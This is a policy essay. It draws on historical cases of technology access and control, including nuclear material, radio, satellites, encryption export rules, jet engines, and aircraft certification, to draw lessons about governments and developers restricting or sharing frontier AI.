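In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe study the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing other technologies. They find that radical plans for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government may back a plan because it expects its rival to reject the plan and take the blame. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they also argue that secrecy can worsen deliberation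 inside governments and undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

The Truman administration hoped to use its monopoly to win concessions from the Soviet Union, but a country that expects to have its own bomb soon has less reason to make them. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States. Chinese AI developers are only months behind, so China would probably have even less reason to accept international control in return for access to American frontier AI.

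Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That is a reasonable warning for people who now propose a single international AI project, though one failure at the start of the Cold War can't show that every such plan would fail.

### Access in return for inspection

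In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed what became the Atoms for Peace programme, under which the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for electricity, medicine and research. The proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957.

The 1954 Act let the United States share civilian nuclear technology with a country that signed an agreement for cooperation. The recipient promised not to use what it received for weapons and accepted checks on its material. In return it got reactors, fuel and training, which most countries could not have produced on their own for many years.

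The checks work because fissile material is easy to count. A country declares how much it has and where it is kept. Inspectors measure the material, compare the result with the operator's records, and leave seals and cameras in place. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors need methods that can detect a loss of about that much.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, extended the bargain to most of the world. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. Countries with nuclear weapons promised to cooperate on peaceful uses, to negotiate towards disarmament, and not to help others get the weapons. The treaty recognised only five countries as nuclear powers, and other countries have resented this ever since.

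This arrangement gave the United States more influence than the 1946 Act had. A country that had built its power grid around American reactors would need American fuel for decades, and the United States could cut off that fuel if the country cheated. But a supplier cannot take back knowledge or the plutonium that a reactor has already made. In May 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

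### The closed order book

The promise of fuel was valuable only while customers trusted the United States to deliver it. For years the US government was the only supplier of enrichment outside the communist countries. It could set prices freely, according to *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986). In mid-1974 it stopped taking new orders because its three plants could not meet the demand it expected.

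It had also offered "conditional" contracts to about forty foreign customers. The United States could supply these customers only if regulators let power companies reuse plutonium as fuel, which would reduce the demand for enriched uranium. The regulators postponed their decision for several years, leaving the customers without firm contracts. In *NSSM 209*, a later memo, Elliott, a member of the National Security Council staff, called the summer's events a "debacle" in which the United States had to abort some foreign contracts and discontinue others.

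The government could have built another enrichment plant, but it wanted private companies to do so. An official warned in the White House's *Uranium Enrichment* (1974) that a government corporation would cost the federal budget billions of dollars. The leading private candidate was Uranium Enrichment Associates, a group headed by the engineering firm Bechtel. The Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group reported that the Bechtel group's plant would cost nearly $3 billion and start operating in the early to mid-1980s. The Bechtel group wanted customers to commit to 80% of the plant's output for 25 years before it started building, and it never built the plant.

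Diplomacy made it harder for customers to see the shortage as purely technical. *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that in June 1974 the United States signed provisional contracts to fuel reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran in order to keep the President's recent promises.

A year later, in *Meeting with the President on June 5 at 2:00 P.M.*, Elliott (1975) gave Secretary of State Henry Kissinger talking points on the damage. Elliott wrote that the closure and the delays that followed had sent customers elsewhere for reactors as well as fuel, costing many billions of dollars in trade, and that "we have contrived to bring our nuclear competitors into existence". Kissinger was arguing for a new government plant, so he had a reason to make the damage sound as bad as possible.

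The claim about competitors can't be literally true, because the two main European competitors already existed. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty that led to Urenco in 1970, and Eurodif, a French-led group, dates from 1973. Governments and companies had decided to challenge the American monopoly before the United States stopped taking new orders.

But the closure probably helped them grow. In July 1974 a British minister told Parliament that the European Communities had passed a resolution on their own enrichment capacity (Hansard, 1974). Elliott's memo cites a cable from Paris saying that the French would go ahead with a second Eurodif plant if the United States kept hesitating. Elliott thought such a plant could take the whole foreign market for at least two years. The United States later improved its terms. An official told the NRC, the American nuclear regulator,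 that the earlier contracts had put the risk on the power companies, while in those offered from 1978 the government shared it.

For AI, this suggests that a supplier can damage its reputation without meaning to deny anyone access. It also suggests judging how much the June 2026 cut-off helped sovereign AI projects by whether those already under way got more money or customers because of it.

### Are chips the new fissile material?

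Comparisons between nuclear technology and AI need some equivalent of fissile material, and model weights are a poor candidate because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. An inspector can detect the theft of a kilogram of plutonium by measuring what is left in the vault. With model weights, an inspector could confirm that a data centre in Germany held an authorised copy, but could not confirm that nobody had made another.

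Advanced chips are a better candidate for government control. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. A government can count them, restrict their sale, and perhaps inspect the data centers that house them. An AI version of Atoms for Peace might offer chips to countries that let inspectors check how the chips are used.

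A bomb always needs fissile material, and the amount it needs doesn't fall much from year to year, while better training methods let AI developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls do little against someone who already has the weights. They mainly slow development of the next model and limit how many copies someone can run. Chips also have many harmless uses, and people can rent them over the internet without importing any.

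A country that buys hosted access to AI is most like one that bought uranium enrichment services, because the customer gets the product while the supplier keeps the plant. A typical reactor refuels about every 18 months and replaces only a third of its fuel each time, so a power company that lost its supplier had some time to respond. Anthropic's customers had no such reserve in June 2026. But AI customers who can switch to another developer's model recover much sooner than power companies that had to wait for a new enrichment plant, which took most of a decade to build.

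Ownership also differs. The 1946 Act could make the government the owner of all fissile material with little disruption because the Army's wartime project already owned nearly all of it. The bomb had no paying customers, whereas frontier models come from private companies with foreign customers and foreign staff, so restricting them costs money immediately. In this respect, the enrichment business of 1974 is a better comparison than the bomb.

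Those who reject the analogy can make a strong case from nuclear history. The controls that worked best were on material, while secrecy failed against the Soviet Union within four years, even though leaking secrets could be punished by death. A frontier model is information, which is the part of nuclear technology that the United States failed to keep to itself. Access to a frontier model can also make everyone a little safer, as when another hospital uses one to find the flaws in its own software, whereas another country with a bomb makes the world more dangerous.

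I find this persuasive as an argument against trying to deny AI to other countries for years.

The nuclear precedent is a weaker argument against a short delay that gives defenders a head start. AI also differs because a developer can host a model for an ally to use and keep the weights, whereas Congress in 1946 had no way to let the British use a weapon design without showing it to them.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to hosting came in the late 1950s, when the United States placed Thor missiles at British bases but kept the warheads in American custody. Britain could not fire the missiles without American consent, though it still had its own nuclear bombs.

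## How did governments respond to foreign control of telecommunications?

Telecommunications networks mostly began as businesses, unlike the first atomic bombs and the plants that made them, which the US government owned. Governments started to worry about who controlled the networks only after people had come to depend on them. Some governments then built their own networks, while others changed the rules for the company that already had one.

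### Marconi turns away a rival's ships

Guglielmo Marconi's company, founded in London in 1897, was the first to use radio commercially. It built stations on the coasts of Britain, North America and parts of continental Europe, and equipped ships to exchange Morse code with them. Marconi stations refused to communicate with ships that carried another maker's radio set, except in emergencies. Shipowners wanted the set that could reach the most stations, so every station Marconi built made it harder for competitors to sell equipment. The company argued that competitors' sets infringed its patents and that rivals had no right to use stations it had paid for.

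In early 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed to America on a liner with Marconi wireless equipment and returned on one with German equipment. Waterbury (1903) reports in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* that operators at a Marconi station exchanged messages with the second liner until they found that it carried a rival's equipment, then refused to take any more. The emperor responded by calling an international conference, which Waterbury attended for the United States.

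Germany also strengthened its own suppliers. Its two main radio groups, one backed by Siemens and the other by AEG, had been fighting over patents. In 1903, with the emperor's encouragement, they merged their radio businesses into Telefunken, which could use both groups' patents. The German navy, army and post office all bought from it. German equipment was already competitive. The US Navy had bought six makes to compare, though Marconi's company declined to take part, and then ordered 45 more sets of AEG's type.

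Germany therefore had a working alternative almost immediately, but it couldn't make Marconi's stations abroad answer German sets. That required an agreement between governments.

Nine countries sent delegates to Berlin in August 1903. Governments in continental Europe already had a legal monopoly on telegraphy and didn't want a foreign company to gain one in radio, so most of them wanted every coastal station to accept messages from any ship. Britain and Italy both had contracts with Marconi and opposed this. Marconi's defenders said that inferior equipment would spoil the service and that it was too early to regulate a new invention.

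According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), the American delegation answered the technical objection at the 27-country conference in Berlin in October 1906 by saying that the US Navy was using eight different radio systems and was entirely satisfied with the results.

The convention they signed on 3 November obliged coastal stations and ships to exchange messages "without distinction of the wireless telegraph system". Each government had to impose this duty on private companies with stations on its territory or on ships under its flag. The text, which Howeth reprints, let a company use a system that couldn't communicate with others, but only if the incompatibility came from the technology itself and wasn't meant to shut rivals out.

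Exceptions allowed countries with Marconi contracts to join the agreement. Britain could exempt particular Marconi stations if it opened others in the same region that served everyone. Italy could wait until its contract ended. Its delegates openly favoured a similar rule for messages between ships, but the contract kept them from supporting it.

The convention took effect on 1 July 1908, six years after the quarrel over Prince Henry's ship. The US Senate had shelved it the previous winter, after Marconi's American subsidiary complained that the obligation amounted to taking its property. The Senate didn't ratify it until 1912, and by then the Marconi company had given up the policy.

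The interconnection rule worked because many of Marconi's stations stood on the territory of governments that wanted access. A government could set conditions for a station on its own coast, or close it, and France had already confiscated one company's only station there. A Danish company that loses access to Claude is in a weaker position, because the developer and most of the servers are in the United States, where Danish law has little force. The company would also need a right to buy access rather than a duty to interconnect, because AI models, unlike radio stations, don't need to exchange messages with each other.

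Telefunken's example applies better to AI, since a model from another developer is useful on its own. But Germany formed Telefunken by merging two groups whose wireless sets were already competitive with Marconi's, and a country without a frontier developer has nothing similar to merge. Italy's experience is also a warning to governments that sign long exclusive contracts with an AI supplier.

### The US Navy stops a sale

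After the First World War, Marconi's British company wanted exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a high-speed generator that produced a steady radio wave strong enough to cross an ocean. Only General Electric made the machine, and in early 1919 the British company offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters. Britain already dominated the world's undersea cables, and American naval officers feared that it would dominate long-distance radio as well.

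On 7 and 8 April 1919, Rear Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper asked General Electric not to sell its alternator. Howeth writes that they appealed to patriotism, and that Bullard supported the appeal by claiming President Wilson took a personal interest. The company's directors agreed, although they had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and now had no buyer. Nobody looked closely at Wilson's role until 1929, when both he and Bullard were dead.

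The officers proposed that General Electric start its own international radio company and promised to support a government charter giving it a monopoly. The Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, wouldn't sign without consulting the Cabinet and Congress, so General Electric went ahead without the charter. On 5 September it bought the British company's shares in American Marconi, which operated most of the commercial stations in the United States. The British directors were reluctant to sell, but they thought Congress might ban foreign control of American radio stations anyway.

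The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October 1919. Its directors had to be American citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of its stock. RCA still served foreigners. It agreed to exchange traffic with British Marconi and opened its transatlantic service on 1 March 1920, less than eleven months after the Navy's first meeting with General Electric.

RCA could start quickly because the United States already had the best transmitter, trained operators and stations on its own soil. A country trying to replace a foreign AI developer usually has no equivalents. The episode is more relevant to governments that want to restrict their own companies' foreign sales. The US government got General Electric to give up a sale without a law or a formal order. The company wanted good relations with the Navy, and it gained a business in return. An AI developer that loses its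 foreign customers at the government's request has more reason to resist if it gets nothing in exchange.

The Navy's victory was also short-lived in one respect, because vacuum-tube transmitters made the alternator obsolete during the 1920s. RCA's patents and its place in the network mattered more than control of the machine.

### A year of government telephones

The US government took over the telephone network in 1918 for reasons other than foreign ownership, since the largest owner, AT&T, was an American company. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, had argued for public ownership since 1913. During the war he told Congress that government control would guard against spies and that a strike could paralyse the system. There was no immediate emergency, but in July Congress let President Wilson take control for the duration of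 the war. Wilson had signalled that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. He used it six days after signing the law, with effect from 31 July.

The Post Office had nobody who could run a national telephone network, so it told the companies' managers to keep running it. Its contract with AT&T maintained the company's dividend of $8 a share and left the government with the operating risks. Wages and copper prices had risen sharply, and Burleson raised long-distance rates by 20%, introduced charges for new connections and later approved higher local rates. The rate increases totaled roughly $50 million. The network still lost money, and the Treasury had to pay the companies about $13 million.

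Burleson wanted to keep control after the armistice, but by the summer of 1919 he had few allies. Customers had expected lower prices from a government that didn't need to make a profit. State regulators had lost their power over local rates, and the unions found the government a harder opponent than the companies. AT&T wanted its property back. Supporters of the takeover had promised Congress that it would be temporary. The government returned the network on 31 July 1919, after one year.

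Public control may not have caused the losses. AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, testified that costs had risen faster than rates, and the companies would probably have raised prices on their own. The takeover made the government responsible for increases that people would otherwise have blamed on AT&T.

Janson and Yoo see a more general difficulty with government control of industries that change quickly and need a lot of capital. AT&T installed 168,000 telephones in the first three months of 1919 at an average investment of $150 each, or about $25 million. Frontier AI changes even faster than the telephone industry did and needs even more capital. Anyone proposing that a government take over a developer today would have to explain who would pay for the next generation of chips and why the engineers would stay.

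### Sharing satellites, with conditions

The United States offered its allies part ownership of Intelsat, an organization that began in August 1964 and operated communications satellites for its member countries. Each member invested according to its expected use and voted according to its investment. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, managed the system and initially held a 61% share, which allowed it to block any decision. American firms won most of the contracts for building satellites.

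Intelsat's other members wanted a larger role and had some leverage. A satellite link between New York and Paris needs a ground station at each end, so Comsat couldn't offer the service without French cooperation. A permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, limited any one member to 40% of the votes on Intelsat's board and phased out Comsat's role as manager. Countries that depend on American AI have less to bargain with, because a developer can serve users in Paris without a French partner.

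In 1965 President Johnson also approved a policy of protecting Intelsat by withholding American help from foreign satellite projects that might compete with it. France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie, and planned to launch them on the European rocket Europa II. But Europa rockets failed repeatedly, and the European governments cancelled the rocket programme in 1973. Engineers then had to adapt the satellites and their test equipment to an American Thor Delta, as *The utilization programme for the Symphonie satellite* (1978) describes.

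According to Badenoch, in *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA agreed to launch the satellites only if France and Germany used them for experimental and humanitarian purposes, not commercial ones. This condition ended the two countries' hopes of competing with Intelsat. Thor Delta rockets put the satellites into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975.

Ten European countries had already decided on 31 July 1973 to develop their own rocket, later named Ariane. ArianeGroup's *The Genesis of Ariane 1* attributes the programme to the American condition on Symphonie. That account suits a company that sells independent access to space, and it's probably too simple, since France had launched satellites on its own small rocket, Diamant, since 1965. The Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious New Programs Planned* gives more credit to French officials, who persuaded discouraged partners to try again and promised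 that France would pay most of the cost. Venditti (2019), in *Europeanization of Space*, connects Europe's new boldness with a wider loss of confidence in American leadership after Vietnam and Watergate. The French already wanted a rocket, and the condition on Symphonie gave them a concrete example of what dependence meant.

Ariane cost roughly 2 billion francs to develop at 1973 prices and first flew successfully on 24 December 1979. By the late 1980s it was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites, partly because the United States decided to stop selling commercial launches on the Space Shuttle after the Challenger accident in 1986.

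Europe later lost this independence for a time. After a failed launch and delays to Ariane 6, it was short of its own rockets (Dubois, *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis*). In 2024 the EU had to pay the American company SpaceX to launch four of its navigation satellites. A country that wants its own frontier AI model would likewise have to keep paying to replace it, and sooner, because models go out of date much faster than rockets.

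Conditions on use carry over easily to AI. A developer can sell access while forbidding customers to build a competing model, much as NASA sold the launch of Symphonie while forbidding commercial service. The developer of a hosted model is in a stronger position than NASA was because it can cut off access later, whereas NASA could object to how Symphonie's owners used the satellite but couldn't take it back once it was in orbit.

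### Galileo as a backup for GPS

Galileo is the EU's alternative to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The US military runs GPS and lets anyone use the basic signal for free. Until May 2000, it deliberately made that signal less accurate for civilians, with errors of up to about 100 metres. Even after it stopped, European governments remained uneasy about relying on a foreign military for a service that ships, aircraft and telephone networks used every day.

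European transport ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002. American officials objected, partly because one of its signals would have overlapped with a planned military GPS signal, so American forces couldn't have jammed Galileo in a war zone without also jamming their own signal. The two sides agreed on a different signal in 2004. Private companies were supposed to pay for much of the satellites' deployment, but they wouldn't accept the risk, and in 2007 the EU decided to pay for the system itself. Galileo offered its first services on 15 December 2016, after Europe had committed roughly €10 billion.

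| Dependence | Response | Decision | First in use | Time taken | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marconi's coastal stations | Duty to exchange messages | 1902 (dispute) | July 1908 | 6 years | No new network needed |
| British control of American radio | RCA | April 1919 | March 1920 | 11 months | Paid by private companies |
| American rockets | Ariane | July 1973 | December 1979 | 6 years 5 months | 2 billion francs |
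| GPS | Galileo | March 2002 | December 2016 | 14 years 9 months | €10 billion |

In July 2019 a fault interrupted Galileo's service for about a week. Most users hardly noticed, because their phones and other devices could also receive GPS. Much of Galileo's benefit to Europe comes from having both systems, so that a failure or an American decision to restrict GPS doesn't leave it without satellite navigation.

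A company can do something similar with AI for much less money by testing its software on a second developer's model or on an open-weight model before it needs a replacement. A government that wants to build its own frontier model has a harder task than Galileo's designers, who spent nearly 15 years catching up with a service whose basic purpose hardly changed.

### Encryption that foreigners couldn't have

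During the 1990s the United States used export controls to keep strong encryption from foreigners. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed it as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The controls covered machines, software and source code (the text that programmers write). Their main purpose was to let the NSA keep reading foreign communications.

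In practice, companies could usually get permission to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A computer can break such a message by trying every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys:

40-bit key: 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion possibilities

128-bit key: 2¹²⁸ = 2⁸⁸ × 2⁴⁰, or about 300 trillion trillion times as many

Netscape sold the leading web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and 40-bit encryption abroad. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the 40-bit version in eight days, using spare computer time at several institutions.

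Companies complained that the rules cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. The mathematics was public, and programmers outside the United States could write the software. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The rules also restricted source code on disks but not in print, so in 1997 the makers of PGP, a program for encrypting email, exported its source code as books. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program legally.

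Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995, after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code is speech and that the government was requiring him to get permission before he could speak. A federal judge agreed that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. United States*, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and allowed no proper review by a court.

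That ruling never became a lasting precedent because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government changed the export rules before those judges could decide. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of almost any strength to private customers in most countries after a one-time review. People could publish source code online if they notified the government. Exports to sanctioned countries remained prohibited.

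The lawsuit probably helped, especially with the rules on source code, but the government had other reasons to relax the controls. Online shopping needed strong encryption, foreign products were already available, and more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to do so. The administration had also tried letting companies export stronger products if they gave officials a way to recover the keys, but few customers wanted them.

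Some of the damage lasted much longer than the controls. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys that programmers had added for export. Americans were vulnerable too, because they used the same software and it still contained the old code. Selling foreigners an AI model that is worse at finding security flaws could also leave Americans vulnerable if the foreigners maintain software that Americans use.

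Bernstein's argument fits open-weight models best. A developer that posts weights online is publishing them, although courts would still have to decide whether weights count as speech. Hosted access doesn't involve publishing the weights, so an order to close an account looks more like a restriction on selling a service.

The practical argument against the encryption controls is also weaker for hosted AI, because customers have no copy of the model to pass on. Anyone with a copy of PGP could give it to a friend in another country, and the government had almost no way to stop them.

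## What does aviation show about withholding and sharing a technology?

Governments have found aircraft easier to control than encryption, because building an airliner takes factories, experienced engineers and a supply of specialised parts, while programmers could carry PGP across a border as a printed book. Governments have also had more reason to cooperate on aviation, because international airlines need to land in other countries.

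### The patent pool of 1917

The Wright brothers received an American patent in 1906 on their method of controlling an aeroplane in flight. They sued other manufacturers, including Glenn Curtiss, who lost in a federal appeals court in 1914. Curtiss held patents of his own. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, a company that built planes for the Army could expect demands from both Curtiss's company and Wright-Martin, which by then owned the Wright patent.

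The government made Wright-Martin and Curtiss settle without taking over either company. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* describes a threat to "condemn" the patents, meaning to take them and pay compensation. The two companies agreed in June to share their patents and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. Under the agreement, manufacturers could use one another's aircraft patents for a flat fee, initially $200 per plane, most of which went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss. The pool soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, and spared the government from negotiating over each one or fighting about compensation in court.

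It's less clear that the pool produced many more planes. Great Patent's *The Wright Brothers' Patent Nearly Grounded American Aviation* mentions economists who deny that patents held manufacturers back. The Army had also neglected aviation, and American factories struggled to build European designs even under licence, as Hush-Kit's *Those litigious men in their flying machines* (2020) points out. American pilots in France flew mostly French and British planes. Critics attacked the pool as an "Air Trust", and the Justice Department ended it in 1975 on antitrust grounds.

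A government could use the same mix of threats and contracts on AI developers, but they would have to share secrets instead of patents. Patents are public, so a competitor can start using an invention as soon as its owner agrees not to sue. An AI developer's advantage lies mainly in weights and training methods that it keeps secret, and it could not take them back once it had shared them.

### Helium for Germany

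The hydrogen-filled German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people. Helium doesn't burn, and Hugo Eckener, the head of the Zeppelin company, wanted it for the next ship, LZ-130. The United States had practically all the world's supply.

American officials at first favoured exporting helium. Less than three weeks after the fire, Roosevelt (1937), in *Recommendation on a Policy for Helium Export*, sent Congress the advice of five cabinet secretaries, including Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior. They argued that the United States could supply helium and still keep control, because airships lose it quickly, so cutting off the supply "would ground all ships in a very short time". They added that officials could calculate how much an airship needed and sell no more than that.

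The quota they set for Germany in 1938 was 17.9 million cubic feet. Time magazine reported that LZ-130 held a little over 7 million and would lose about 300,000 on each Atlantic crossing, with 18 round trips planned:

7,000,000 + (36 × 300,000) = 17,800,000 cubic feet

That left almost nothing for Germany to stockpile.

Congress allowed helium exports only if six officials all agreed that a sale had no military importance. The government granted a licence on 8 February 1938. However, Dominion's *EXPORT OF HELIUM* (1938), a New Zealand newspaper report, says that the two sides could not agree on a contract that clearly ruled out military use. In March Germany annexed Austria, and Ickes refused to approve the shipment.

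Ickes claimed on 21 April that experts from the State Department, Army and Navy had found the quantity of helium to be militarily important, according to New Zealand Herald's *GAS FOR AIRSHIPS* (1938). But the heads of the Army and Navy told Roosevelt in May that the sale would not give Germany a weapon of any military importance, and the five other officials wanted to go ahead. The White House announced that Roosevelt had no legal power to overrule Ickes. Dominion's *HELIUM BAN* (1938) attributes the refusal mainly to Ickes's political ambitions. But Messersmith, a State Department official who had long respected Eckener, shared Ickes's doubts. In *Memorandum to The Secretary* (1938), he warned that Germany would doubtless use Zeppelins for military purposes in a war.

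LZ-130 flew that September with hydrogen. It never carried paying passengers, but in the summer of 1939 the German air ministry filled it with radio engineers and sent it along the British coast to look for radar stations. The refusal therefore stopped the civilian use, which American officials had been willing to support, but left the military use possible, because the air ministry was prepared to fly without the safer gas that passengers needed. American companies also lost out, since they had hoped that LZ-130 would revive interest in building airships at home.

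Open-weight models may substitute for hosted models as hydrogen did for helium. A hospital that loses access to a hosted model may decide that the open-weight alternative is too unreliable for its patients, while a criminal may be satisfied with a model that has no filters. The secretaries' original plan also looks a lot like hosted access. By refusing to sell any helium, Ickes gave up the influence that Hirschman thought a supplier could gain. But his distrust of the German government was reasonable, and a helium-filled LZ-130 could have flown the same spying missions.

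### A French engine with an American core

In November 1971 General Electric (GE) agreed to develop an airliner engine with Snecma, France's state-owned engine maker. The most valuable part was the core, which GE had designed for the B-1 bomber. A jet engine's core compresses air and burns fuel in it. The hot gas that leaves the core then drives a turbine that turns the large fan at the front.

The US government refused GE an export licence in 1972. The Defense Department feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, according to FlightGlobal. GE Aerospace's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* adds that the bomber was still years from entering service, and that Treasury Secretary George Shultz objected to giving a foreign government technology that American taxpayers had funded.

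GE offered a compromise in early 1973, which Flanigan explained to President Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs*. GE would not export the core until late 1974, would take charge of fitting the whole engine together, and would do the most sensitive testing in the United States. It would also pay the government $20,000 for each engine sold. These payments were expected to total $80 million, which implies sales of about 4,000 engines.

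The division of work protected the core. GE made it, and Snecma made the fan and the turbine that drives the fan. To design its parts, Snecma had to know the core's dimensions and the temperature, pressure and flow of the gas leaving the core, but not how GE made turbine blades that could survive the heat inside.

The Defense Department still preferred an all-American engine. But developing one would cost about $350 million, and neither GE nor its main American competitor, Pratt & Whitney, seemed willing to pay for it alone. Flanigan also thought an American partner would make European companies less likely to form their own engine consortium, though Snecma would become a stronger competitor in the long run. French president Georges Pompidou took a personal interest, and Nixon met him in Iceland at the end of May. Nixon approved the licence on two conditions. France had to sign an agreement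 on protecting the technology and promise not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft, a condition unrelated to keeping secrets from the Soviet Union.

The engine, the CFM56, became the most successful line of commercial jet engines ever developed, by CFM International's own account. The US government used similar terms for another joint engine. The White House's *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement* (1976) recommends a licence on condition that the companies limit what their West German and Italian partners learn and restrict transfers to third countries.

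The US kept control over sales of jointly produced engines. Forecast International notes that in April 2020 GE needed a US licence to send a newer engine from the same partnership to China for the C919 airliner. The US government suspended exports of C919 engines for several weeks in 2025, during a trade dispute.

Hosted access protects a model in much the same way, since a French company that builds a product around an American model never receives a copy it could take apart. The French were in a better position in 1973 than most of Anthropic's foreign customers were in 2026, because Snecma was paying part of the development cost and could offer GE a way into the European market.

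### Airbus

European governments were also paying for a competitor to the American companies that built most of the West's airliners. France and West Germany agreed in May 1969 to develop the Airbus A300. Britain had helped plan it but dropped out that year because it doubted the plane would sell. It rejoined the consortium in 1979.

The A300 entered service in May 1974. Airlines bought so few that in 1977 Airbus lent four to Eastern, an American airline, for six months at almost no charge. Eastern liked them and ordered 23. In 2003, 34 years after the original agreement, Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

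Governments covered much of the cost through loans that Airbus repaid from sales, so taxpayers bore the loss if a plane failed. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization, which upheld much of the complaint in 2011. By the US government's count, Airbus had received about $18 billion in subsidised financing. The organisation also found that Boeing had received unlawful subsidies.

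Airbus still depended on the United States. The first A300s had GE engines, and many of its later A320s used the CFM56. Europe gained a large industry and gave airlines a second supplier, but the US government could have stopped American companies from selling Airbus the parts it needed. A European AI developer that trains its models on American chips would have a similar weakness.

Airbus could start late and still compete because manufacturers sell the same type of airliner for decades, an advantage a new AI developer would not have.

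### Trusting another country's inspectors

Countries that buy foreign aircraft also have to decide whether the aircraft are safe. In December 1944, 52 countries signed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. It requires each member to recognise another member's certificate that a plane is fit to fly, if the standards behind the certificate meet the agreed international minimum. A plane registered in Brazil can therefore land in Lisbon without Portuguese inspectors examining it first.

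A regulator approves the design of each new type of aircraft by issuing a type certificate. Countries have made bilateral agreements so that one regulator doesn't have to repeat all of another's work. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, the regulator in the manufacturer's home country does most of the checking. The other regulator concentrates on new features and on points where its own rules differ.

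The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, accepted the design the same month. The FAA had let Boeing employees do many of the checks on its behalf, so European passengers relied partly on Boeing's assessment of its own plane.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly.

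China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the plane. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the FAA did the same later that day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

After the crashes, other regulators were less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment. EASA reviewed the redesigned MAX itself. The FAA allowed flights to resume in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021 and added some requirements. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, though poor relations with the United States may have contributed to that delay. The EU kept its agreement with the United States and continued to rely on the FAA, but more conditionally.

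### Do AI regulators have anything to certify?

Aviation regulators agree on how to measure risk. For large airliners, they generally require that any failure likely to destroy the plane happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that rate from tests and from the failure rates of individual parts. Investigators publish what they learn from crashes, and manufacturers change their designs in response.

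These methods don't guarantee good decisions. After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. But others could later examine the estimate and criticise the decision.

Nobody can yet give a comparable figure for a frontier model. AISI's simulated attacks show what a model can do under particular conditions, but not how often someone will use it to cause a disaster. Misuse is also harder to predict than mechanical failure because attackers adapt and keep trying new ways past a model's filters.

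Speed is another difficulty. The FAA has often taken years to certify a new type of aircraft. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill to shorten the process for electric air taxis and similar aircraft. A leading AI model often loses first place within two months. Developers also adjust their filters after release, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new test.

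### Could certification replace cut-offs?

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a system modelled on the FAA. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that the most powerful models should have to be tested by qualified outsiders for their ability to assist cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control, or speed up AI research that worsens these dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

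The proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, Quartz (2026) reports. For a sense of scale, suppose that a developer has 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A regulator can check such a threshold before a model is finished, but it's only a rough guide to danger. A developer might use distillation to make a capable model that stays below the limit.

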